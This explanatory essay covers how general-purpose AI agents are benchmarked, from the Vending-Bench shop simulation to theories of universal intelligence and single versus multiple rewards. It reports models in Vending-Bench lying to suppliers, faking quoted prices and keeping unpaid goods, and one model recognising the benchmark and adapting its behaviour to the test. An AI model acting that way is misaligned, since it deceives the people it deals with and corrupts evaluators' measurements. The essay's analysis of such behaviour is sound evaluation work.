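# Benchmarking general-purpose AI agents: one open-ended environment, many tasks, and the choice of a performance metric

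## What does it mean to benchmark a general-purpose agent?

A benchmark is a fixed test that lets researchers compare different systems under the same conditions. Most benchmarks in artificial intelligence cover one skill, such as labelling photographs or answering examination questions. A general-purpose agent is harder to test. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and acts on it, and "general-purpose" means that its developers want it to handle many different tasks, possibly including some they never thought of. Some researchers put such an agent in a single rich environment and score how far it gets. Others give it many separate tasks and must then decide whether and how to combine the results. Early work of both kinds relied heavily on video games. More recent benchmarks often test language models, the programs behind chatbots, in environments that include websites,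 computers and small simulated businesses.

### The parts of a test, in one simulated shop

*Vending-Bench 2* is a benchmark of this newer type from Andon Labs, a company that gives AI agents businesses to run. A language model runs a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee for the machine and has one simulated year to make money. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

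The environment is everything the agent acts on: the suppliers, the customers, the calendar and the rules that turn a price into sales. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the paper on the original version, describes those rules. Each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which sets how steeply sales fall as the price rises. The simulator then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise. The agent is not given these numbers and has to work them out from the sales reported to it each morning.

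A task is what the agent has to achieve in that environment. In 2015 Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, in *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, defined it as turning one state of the world into a goal state, or maintaining a goal state despite disturbances. They call a task and its world together a "task-environment". One environment can hold several tasks. The vending machine, for example, could also be used to test whether an agent can keep water in stock through a hot summer.

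Thórisson and colleagues also give a small example, a 21-line program in which an agent starts at (4, 10) on a grid and has to reach (3, 3), moving at most one square along each axis per step. Some lines describe the grid and the moves. Others make it a task by giving the agent a reward of 10 at the goal and a penalty of 1 for each step that doesn't reach it, and by ending the run on arrival.

Those payments are rewards, the numbers that an environment gives an agent during a run and that a learning agent learns to maximise. The return is their sum over the run. The quickest route takes seven steps, six at −1 and one at 10, for a return of 4. An agent that wanders and arrives on its twentieth step gets −9. Designers of learning agents often discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ a little below 1 for every step of delay:

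$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 1 this is the plain sum. With γ = 0.9 the seven-step route is worth about 0.63.

A language model on its own only produces text, so an agent also needs a harness, the software that feeds the model observations, gives it tools and memory, and passes on its actions. The original Vending-Bench used a simple loop. On every turn, the harness gave the model the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of the history, offered it tools and three kinds of external memory, and executed whatever the model chose. A second agent did physical tasks, such as filling the machine. Backlund and Petersson kept the loop basic because a more elaborate one can raise a model's performance and may favour some models over others.

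A score measures a model and its harness together, even where the leaderboard lists only the model. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) held the environments fixed, did no further training of the model and changed only the harness, which used OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A small change to the prompt improved results across environments. Andon Labs added better note-taking and reminder tools for version 2, which is one of the reasons not to compare dollar figures between the two versions.

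### Reward, metric and capability

Vending-Bench 2 tests models that have already been trained. They are instructed to maximise the bank balance, and nothing in the shop serves as a training reward. Andon Labs afterwards computes a metric, which is the number or numbers that evaluators calculate from runs to compare agents.

Training an agent in the shop would require a reward, and several choices look sensible. If the daily reward is the change in the agent's bank balance, the rewards add up to the final balance minus the opening $500, so undiscounted return and the metric rank agents identically. If the reward is the day's sales revenue instead, the agent can do well for a while by selling for 50 cents what it bought for a dollar. Discounting can also make the reward disagree with the metric, though this is harder to spot. With γ = 0.99 per day, $150 received in sixty days has a discounted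 value of about $82. An agent that maximises discounted return would therefore not spend $100 now on stock that will bring in $150 in sixty days and, other things equal, would end the year with $50 less on the metric.

The two quantities are more similar in research on games from the Atari, an early home console. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) defines an agent's raw score in a game as its undiscounted return, averaged over the last ten stretches of training and over five runs.

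An evaluator's choice of metric can change which agent ranks first. The original Vending-Bench ranked agents by net worth, meaning cash in hand, cash still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Version 2 counts only the money in the bank. An agent that finished with $600 in the bank and $1,000 of unsold cans would beat one with $1,200 in the bank and $100 of cans by net worth, $1,600 to $1,300, but would lose by bank balance, $600 to $1,200.

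Something close to this happened in practice. In the run with the highest net worth, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it should have restocked the machine from its own storage, which Backlund and Petersson interpreted as a degree of mismanagement. Only one of the ten runs by the two leading models ended with more cash than the opening $500, and it was not this one. The ranking also depends on how repeated runs are summarised. Sonnet's mean net worth over five runs was $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and the human ranked first when worst runs were compared, though with only one run the human had fewer chances of a bad result.

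Evaluators use a metric to judge a capability, which Andon Labs describes as staying coherent and managing a business successfully over a year. A bank balance is evidence of that capability, but it also depends on other things, including the agent's honesty. In September 2026, Andon Labs ran three new models six times each and published the results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, second only to GPT-6 Astra at $15,515, but it also lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged $9,235, cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices.

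Andon Labs counts a wrong price as a lie only if the model had the correct price in its context as it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the price up deliberately, so ordinary memory errors aren't counted. Lying doesn't explain the ranking, since Astra came first and, according to the company, never lied. But a dollar saved with a fake quote adds as much to the balance as a dollar saved by finding a cheaper wholesaler, and the balance alone doesn't show how the money was saved.

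An agent's guesses about the test can also affect its score. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays an Andon Labs post about Claude Fable 5.2. The model recognised the benchmark and recalled from the published paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it got no wholesale discount and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, against $16,484 for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to the model's reluctance to take risks, since it also bargained weakly and lost track of things. The final balance does not show how much of the gap came from poor management and how much from caution about being tested.

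### Three meanings of "general"

Researchers use "general" for at least three things, and a good score can establish one without the others.

Sometimes "general-purpose" describes a learning algorithm that developers train from scratch on each task. *The Curse of Diversity* used 55 Atari games with five runs each, so testing one method there takes 275 separate training runs, each producing an agent for one game. Such an algorithm could learn to run a vending machine and then, in a separate training run, learn to run a bakery, but the bakery agent would know nothing about vending.

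Sometimes "general-purpose" describes a single trained agent that does many tasks. The same agent runs both the machine and the bakery, and it may have practised both. AgentBench, a set of eight environments for language models, is well suited to testing this. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* makes the requirement explicit by deploying each version of its agent unchanged in every environment.

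The most demanding use of "general-purpose" is for an agent that handles tasks it has never met. The General Game Playing competition has tested for this by giving a program the rules of an unfamiliar, board-game-like problem in a formal language and having it play, so its developers cannot build in tricks for that game. The competition covers only a narrow class of games, which Thórisson and colleagues note must be finite and synchronous. Outside such competitions, evaluators need held-out tasks, which they keep from the agent and its developers until the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends holding out whole environments, since new tasks on a familiar website may require little that is new. It distinguishes zero-shot transfer, where the agent enters the new environment with no further training, from few-shot adaptation, where it gets a few demonstrations first.

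This condition is hard to guarantee with language models because developers train them on so much published text. Fable 5.2 had evidently been exposed to the Vending-Bench paper. A shop that was new to every model in February 2025 may be familiar to later models, at least in outline.

One benchmark can also combine these meanings. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) tests agents that learn from scratch and models with prior training on the same 37 tasks, which cover six categories of capability. This makes the comparison fairer than it would be with two separate benchmarks. But even if a from-scratch learner and a language model tie, the learner's score reflects what an algorithm can learn by practising these tasks, while the language model's score largely reflects its prior training.

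### Many worlds, or one large one

Thórisson and colleagues hold that no single task or environment can assess general intelligence, since general intelligence lets a system perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of tasks it wasn't prepared for. They say that evaluating lifelong learning, in which a system keeps adapting and learning new things, requires either many different task-environments or one big, complex environment that holds many tasks and keeps changing. In both cases, they say, software should ideally generate the tests from a high-level specification, so that evaluators always have new ones.

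The single environment they have in mind holds many tasks and is much broader than one vending machine. Designers could build it from small tasks by copying a task, changing its starting state, letting its variables depend on those of another, and making the agent solve both with the same sensors and controls. They also don't want the environment to produce only a single number. They object that most existing methods yield one performance score, which gives little insight and isn't comparable with scores on other tasks.

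The question of "one world or many" combines three decisions that designers can make separately: how many worlds to build, how many rewards or goals to set in them, and how many scores to report. Crafter, a small survival game, has one world and one reward but reports a separate success rate for each achievement.

| Design | Worlds | Rewards or goals | Scores reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 | one | one | one: final bank balance |
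| Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench | one | one | net worth, with units sold and days until sales stop beside it |
| Crafter | one | one | a success rate per achievement, plus a combined score |
| Joined tasks, after Thórisson and colleagues | one | one per task | open to the evaluator |
| A suite of Atari games | dozens | one per game | one per game, an average, or both |

The metric, in the last column, is by far the easiest to change. Evaluators who have kept their records can compute a new metric years later, but a new world or reward requires running the agents again, and perhaps retraining them.

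### Scores on a human scale

Different tasks usually have scores in different units, and an average of raw points would mostly reflect whichever game awards the most. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which proposed Atari games as a test for general agents, tried dividing each score by the absolute value of a random agent's score. In Freeway, random play earns close to 0, so respectable scores of 10 to 20 became normalized scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, no learning agent got a normalized score above 1.

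Researchers now commonly use two reference points, random play and a human player. The human-normalised score, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) defines it, is

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists average scores for Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, of 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the reference human. An agent that averages 16.1 points is 50% of the way from random play to the human score, since (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.4 / 28.8 = 50%. In Seaquest, 50% takes about 21,000 points, based on the same list.

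A value of 1 means the agent performed as well as the human, 0 means it performed as well as random play, and a negative value means it did worse than random play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) takes the absolute value of the denominator, which changes the result only if the reference human did worse than random play.

The human score in this formula is a fixed number for each game. It originally came from professional game testers, and researchers rarely measure it again. *Object-Centric Attention* used the old human scores even for altered versions of the games, though it conceded that the right approach would be to test people on those versions. *The Arcade Learning Environment* had already warned that human scores have their own problems.

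How a model compares with a human on the vending machine task can depend heavily on the human chosen. In the original benchmark, the human was one person with no prior knowledge of the task, who played for five hours, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean net worth was 2.6 times as high. For version 2, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. Gemini 4 Carbon, a much newer model in a harder shop, reaches about 26% of that figure. *AutoVend* (2026) uses a simple rule-based program for controlling stock as the reference point instead of a human. Its agent runs a network of vending machines and is charged for every restocking visit. Four of the five language models tested did worse than the program.

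## Is there an ideal measure of general ability?

A score on a human scale depends on which human set the scale and which tasks the evaluators picked. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid both dependencies. They condensed many informal definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then wrote a formula for it that covers every environment a computer could simulate, with one restriction on rewards. Nobody can calculate the formula's exact value for a real agent, but it is still useful because ordinary benchmarks are special cases of it and some of the main objections to it also apply to them.

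### Every environment, weighted by simplicity

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here E is the set of environments, μ is one of them, and V is the agent's expected return in μ. The formula weights each expected return by 2^(−K(μ)) and adds up the results.

E is restricted to environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Vending-Bench would qualify only if its dollar scores were rescaled. The cap stops an environment with large rewards from outweighing the others, as Freeway's normalised scores in the thousands would. It also makes discounting unnecessary. Legg and Hutter didn't want a discount factor because it limits how far ahead an agent plans, to about 20 steps when γ = 0.95, and for any limit some task needs a longer horizon.

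K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one with an 11-bit program gets 1/2,048.

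The weights have to be uneven, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight in a finite sum. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces a similar choice, and under these weights it does better on average if it assumes the simple explanation. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. For example, an elaborate world that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

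### Choosing a benchmark means choosing weights

Suppose that only three environments exist. In one, the agent earns rewards by alternating between two buttons. In another, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn a larger one by sliding down. The third is chess. Legg and Hutter use these examples, but the numbers below are made up, and real environments need much longer programs. A learning agent keeps statistics on which actions have earned rewards, and loses some reward while it is finding out. A chess program repeats a single action in any environment other than chess.

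| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Learner's return | Chess program's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Slide | 5 | 1/32 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.6/8 + 0.4/32 ≈ 0.088, and the chess program scores 0.2/32 + 1/1,024 ≈ 0.007. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learner, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial regularities outside chess.

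Changing only the weights changes the same agents' overall scores. With all the weight on chess, as in a benchmark with a single world, the chess program wins by 1 to 0. With a third of the weight on each environment, as in a suite whose designers average over the tasks, it wins by 0.40 to 0.33. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out more generally that the formula still defines a measure of intelligence when E is a smaller set of environments.

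Benchmark designers weight tasks even if they never write the weights down. A plain average over ten mazes and one trading game gives the mazes ten elevenths of the weight, and everything outside the suite gets none. In a single rich world, the reward similarly determines how much each activity counts. Some evaluators instead report a median or a separate score for each task. Neither is a weighted sum, but these evaluators have still chosen which environments to include.

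### Sampling what nobody can compute

Legg and Hutter say that their definition is not a practical test. Finding K requires showing that no shorter program describes the same environment, but some shorter programs may still be running, and no general procedure can tell whether a running program will ever stop. They defend using an uncomputable definition by comparing it with the definition of a random sequence. If mathematicians defined "random" as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it better to define the ideal cleanly and accept that tests will only approximate it.

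Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test by sampling. They generated random programs, treated each one as an environment, let an agent act in it and averaged the rewards. Each extra bit of length halves the chance that random bits will spell out a given program, so short programs come up more often. The sampling therefore supplies the weights, and nobody has to know K. The programs were written in a version of BF, a language with eight symbols. They discarded programs that ran for too long, and ran each of the others twice, once with the rewards reversed in sign, so that random play would score zero.

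Legg and Veness tested six agents, ranging from one that acts at random to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. AIXI weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected, with MC-AIXI first. In a separate test, MC-AIXI's score rose consistently as it put more effort into planning. In shorter trials it did worse relative to the other agents, apparently because its model of the world takes longer to learn, while the order of the others stayed the same.

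This shows that the idea can be made to work, but it is fairly weak evidence that the test measures intelligence, because the winner approximates the agent that is best by definition and the researchers themselves chose "the expected order". Legg and Veness accept that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. They got similar results with larger and smaller sets of symbols and with the outputs in a different order, but they tried only one programming language.

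### The choice of reference machine

The language matters because K is the length of a program on a particular computer, called the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program that lets one machine simulate the other. This change is usually harmless when measuring complexity, but K is an exponent in the weights, so a difference of 8 bits changes a weight by a factor of 256.

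Suppose the toy example used another machine, with the rules of chess built in. Chess would then take 2 bits, the buttons 6 and the slide 8. The chess program would score about 0.25 and the learner about 0.01, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could depend on the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the definition itself does not limit the effect. One of their proofs uses an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, or to "hell", where it is 0 forever. They discount and rescale rewards so that returns still lie between 0 and 1. They put almost all the weight on this environment and make AIXI's first action the one that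 leads to hell. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They also show that for every computable policy, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score.

No one would choose these machines for a benchmark, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But they found no satisfactory rule for telling natural machines from unnatural ones. One could require the chosen machine and some standard machine to be able to simulate each other with short programs, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The requirement wouldn't rule out much either, because by Leike and Hutter's bound, one of their rigged machines may need only about ten extra bits to simulate an ordinary one.

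Even if researchers agreed on a machine, there would still be an objection to the weights themselves. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A shop with suppliers, customers and weather presumably has a complexity far above 100 bits, so running it well would add almost nothing to the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

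### Chollet: how efficiently does the agent learn?

The AI researcher François Chollet makes a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill is only the output of intelligence, and that developers can raise an agent's skill at a given task as much as they like with built-in knowledge or extra practice. Suppose two agents each end the year on the vending machine with $10,000, but only one had read the paper describing how the shop works. They have shown the same skill, but Chollet would credit the one that hadn't read the paper with more intelligence, because it started with less knowledge.

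He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases this as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that it took. To make the parts precise, Chollet again uses the length of the shortest program, which he writes as H. A system's priors on a task are

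$$P = \frac{H(\text{solution}) - H(\text{solution} \mid \text{initial system})}{H(\text{solution})}$$

where the second H in the numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution when it can use the untrained system for free. If a solution takes 1,000 bits from scratch and 400 bits with the initial system at hand, P is 0.6.

Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution still missing once one has the shortest program that does perfectly in training. Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", so a very short program can get both right by answering "true" only for positive numbers. That program gets the test point wrong, because −0.1 is labelled "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

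Chollet also thinks that "universal" intelligence is the wrong goal, because he considers human thinking highly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest possible rules. He therefore wants to measure machines on tasks that matter to humans, and in his formalism the evaluator sets a value for each task. These values still act as weights, and he calls the choice between one range of tasks and another subjective.

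Chollet's measure shares two problems with universal intelligence. H is no easier to compute than K, and it also depends on a reference machine, which can matter a good deal in a ratio of two finite program lengths. Priors are also hard to count. To get around this, Chollet proposes ARC, a benchmark whose tasks need only the knowledge humans seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Its interactive successor is ARC-AGI-3. But he says evaluators shouldn't use such a test on systems with more extensive priors. Language models have far more extensive priors, and outsiders usually can't find out exactly what was in their training data. Applied strictly, his condition rules out many of the agents that people now most want to compare.

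Researchers also disagree about whether the definition of intelligence should include efficiency. Legg and Hutter say that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Their example concerns computing resources, whereas Chollet's proposal concerns knowledge and practice. Their own measure, universal intelligence, already penalises slow learners through the reward they miss. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, questions whether intelligence is only efficient skill acquisition but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The proposal makes most sense for predicting how an agent will cope with tasks it hasn't met. A shop owner who needs an agent for one familiar job cares more about its skill at that job than about how efficiently it learned.

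### AI GameStore: which games do people make and play?

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) would still measure skill but change the weights. They would test agents on all the games that people could invent for other people to enjoy, weighting each game by how likely humans are to create and spread it. They object to universal weights because most of the weight would go to games that nobody would build or want to play.

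The environments that Legg and Veness sampled support this. Programs of fewer than five symbols produced nothing very interesting, and many of those with around 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them. They also mention a related test by other researchers, in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in small, randomly built environments. A scale on which people score so low may measure something real, but it isn't much help in finding out whether a machine can do what people do.

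The argument for games is that people design them as small versions of real activities, such as planning, negotiating and finding one's way around, and have long used play to prepare for life. This is plausible as a claim about people, but a machine with a high score in games wouldn't necessarily be good at the work they resemble, particularly if its developers trained it on games. Popularity is also an odd measure of importance, since people want agents to do many tasks, such as reconciling invoices, that few would choose as a game.

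Nobody knows the distribution over all possible human games either, so Ying and colleagues approximate it with popular titles from Apple's App Store and the games platform Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, then had a language model check, among other things, that each could be played within a few minutes and, unlike poker, didn't need much specialised knowledge. They compared seven models with human players on the remaining 100 games, which all count equally, however many people play the originals. These weights come from the app charts and the filters at least as much as from human culture. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the games are mostly casual and cover only a small part of the space of possible human games.

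Chollet's approach brings out another problem with weighting games by popularity. People write more about popular games, so the games with the most weight are likely to be the ones that language models know best. Ying and colleagues reduce this risk by rebuilding the games and keeping 90% of them private, though a rebuilt game still has the core mechanics of the original.

Legg and Veness had already considered similar weights. They suggested that a complex reference machine could resemble the real world, making each challenge as likely in the test as in life, but thought it would be much harder to develop than BF. Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of machine could make almost any agent appear highly intelligent. The same freedom would let evaluators weight the formula toward human concerns, though they would still have to decide whose challenges to represent and how common each kind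 is for those people.

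## Could a single reward in a single rich world be enough?

Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Ying and colleagues would all test an agent on many tasks, so they each have to decide how much every task counts. Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind proposed an approach that seems to avoid this decision. In *Reward is enough* (2021), they argue that general intelligence can come from maximising a single reward in a single environment, provided the environment is complex enough.

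### How one goal could require many abilities

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Another example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. It has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, predict from conversation when someone is about to make a mess, and encourage young children to make less mess.

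The reasoning is that the natural world is too complex for an agent to earn much reward without reaching many subgoals. Reaching them takes perception, memory, planning and social skill. An agent that maximises its reward must therefore have these abilities, even if nobody rewarded them directly.

Silver and colleagues claim that abilities such as object recognition would appear under many rewards that were not chosen to produce them. This is a much stronger claim than saying that an agent could learn to recognise objects if it were rewarded for each one it named correctly. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as it can, it may need to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new machinery or even build a pebble-collecting company. They conclude that the choice of reward may matter fairly little in a world as complex as ours.

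"Reward is enough" takes its best evidence from the board game Go. Researchers had long worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and struggled to combine the results. DeepMind's program AlphaZero had one reward, which was 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings, learned to play safe when ahead and combined all its skills in one style of play. With the same method it learned a different set of skills in chess.

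This shows that one reward can produce many skills, but they are all skills at a board game. The chess program in the previous section's toy example also had one reward and one world, and it was nearly useless elsewhere. The argument therefore depends heavily on how rich the world is.

If the argument is right, an evaluator could build one rich world and record one return, without having to combine scores from different tasks. Silver and colleagues contrast their proposal with definitions of general intelligence that use a set of environments, including Legg and Hutter's. An animal may find a new tree one day, injure itself the next and then live through a drought. Nobody separates or labels these tasks for it, and it has to apply what it learned earlier to each one. Tests in the games NetHack and Minecraft and in simulated businesses come closest to this single-world design.

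However, an evaluator has to reason in the opposite direction, from a score to an ability. Silver and colleagues argue that an agent with the highest possible reward would have every ability that the world requires, but real agents fall well short of the maximum, and there can be many ways to reach a middling score. One pebble collector might gather 1,000 pebbles by finding an excellent beach, and another might gather 900 by persuading a village to help. The higher score wouldn't be evidence that the first agent had any social skill. Silver and colleagues also expect different worlds and rewards to produce forms of intelligence whose abilities can't be compared, so a score from one world may be little help in judging an agent trained in another.

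### How rich a world, and can an agent learn in it?

Silver and colleagues don't say how complex the world has to be. They consider the choice of environment important for particular applications but less profound than the choice of objective. The environment matters more to a benchmark designer, because an agent has no reason to acquire an ability that never increases its reward. For example, an agent that runs a vending machine entirely through text messages has no use for vision, however long the simulation lasts.

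Richard Sutton, one of the four researchers, has since argued with Khurram Javed that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They call this the "big world hypothesis" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about a company they founded. If they are right, every simulated benchmark is less rich than the natural world on which the original argument relies. A simulator might still be rich enough to require many abilities, but its designers would have to show that it was.

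It is also uncertain whether agents can learn successfully in such a world. Silver and colleagues treat this question separately from their main hypothesis, and only conjecture that powerful agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) will in practice become intelligent in complex environments. They give no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. They also note that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything. So even if a single reward is enough as an objective, an agent may still need a great deal of built-in knowledge or experience to achieve it.

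An agent that gets very little reward at first could still learn from its other observations, for example by predicting what happens next or by watching other agents. This makes the conjecture more plausible. The agent would then learn from more than the reward, but the reward would still determine its goal.

The record since then is mixed. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) concede that earlier reinforcement learning didn't move from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended reality. Language models trained on human text achieved a much wider range of skills. They still expect learning from experience to overtake learning from human data, and cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated another 100 million by interacting with a proof system. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International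 Mathematical Olympiad. But it started from human work, and formal proof has an unusually clear reward, so its success only modestly supports the original conjecture.

Silver has since left DeepMind to test his view more directly. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he considers language models fundamentally limited because developers build them on human knowledge. *Fortune* put his company's value at $5 billion in Kahn (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Investors evidently take the idea seriously, but the valuation doesn't show that it works.

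### The case for several rewards

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept much of the original argument, including the claim that one reward can be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge and learn to imitate. But they object to the assumption that the reward should be a scalar, a single number. They would instead give an agent a vector, a list with one number for each objective. A self-driving car might get separate rewards for short journeys, low energy use and avoiding harm.

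They point out that animals have many drives, which work on different timescales. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. The brain may measure different rewards on something like a common scale, but the value of each reward changes with the animal's condition, since food is worth more to a hungry animal.

This is good evidence against a fixed set of weights. It doesn't rule out a scalar reward, which could also be larger for eating when the animal is hungry. Evolution is evidence for both sides to some extent. Vamplew and colleagues agree that it optimises for one thing, reproductive fitness, but stress that it did so by producing animals with many separate drives. Silver and colleagues allow that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designer's goal.

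The two groups also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases and prefer to solve the general problem of maximising reward. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so an agent that can handle vectors can also handle scalars. A scalar learner can take on a problem with several objectives only after someone has decided how to trade them off.

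Adding rewards into a single number causes problems when goals change. Suppose a kitchen robot learns from the sum of a cleanliness reward and a reward for healthy meals, and its owner then decides only the meals matter. A reward of 5 could have come from a spotless kitchen, a good dinner or some of each, so the robot can't work out from its past rewards what to do now. A robot that had received the two numbers separately could have learned in advance how to do well on either. Vamplew and colleagues think such changes are likely over an agent's lifetime.

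Silver and Sutton later accepted part of this objection. They write that pursuing a single reward does not, on the surface, seem to suit a general-purpose AI that people can steer. They propose letting the user shape the reward. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output the reward as a single number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or on an exam result for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction would help correct the network over time.

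The agent would still maximise a scalar, but the network computing it would have access to many separate measurements. Silver and Sutton also want the agent to learn a model that predicts, for example, how its advice will affect a user's sleep. An agent with a good model could probably plan for a new reward without starting again, which removes much of the advantage that Vamplew and colleagues claim for vector rewards. The remaining disagreement is largely about where to keep the separate measurements and which parts of the system have access to them.

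Safety is the other main objection. Vamplew and colleagues liken the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. In their more ordinary example, software that trades a household's solar power might submit false bids, because bluffing lowers the bill and the reward doesn't penalise it. GPT-6 Sol behaved similarly in the vending test when it lied to its suppliers.

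They propose that an agent should work out good behaviours for many possible trade-offs between its objectives, so that people can choose one, review what happened and choose differently next time. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, such an agent could recognise that it had never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, and could shut down or ask someone what to do.

This should make an agent's choices easier to understand and correct, but the objectives still have to be the right ones. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) mentions a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it. The robot could hide the mess just as easily if cleanliness were one of five rewards. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't guarantee a manageable system, since a superintelligent agent might deceive the people overseeing it.

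Several rewards may not be easier to design than one, either. Vamplew and colleagues think it is usually simpler to specify objectives separately than to combine them into one number. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also describes a single scalar as insufficient, but calls non-scalar rewards complex to design. Cleanliness and health are easier to measure separately than as a combined value, but someone still has to choose between a robot that cleans well and one that cooks well.

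### Three policies that weights can't rank as their owner wants

The usual way to turn several objectives into one number is linear scalarisation, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Silver and colleagues list weighted combinations among the things a scalar reward can represent. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some good compromises never get the highest total, whatever the weights.

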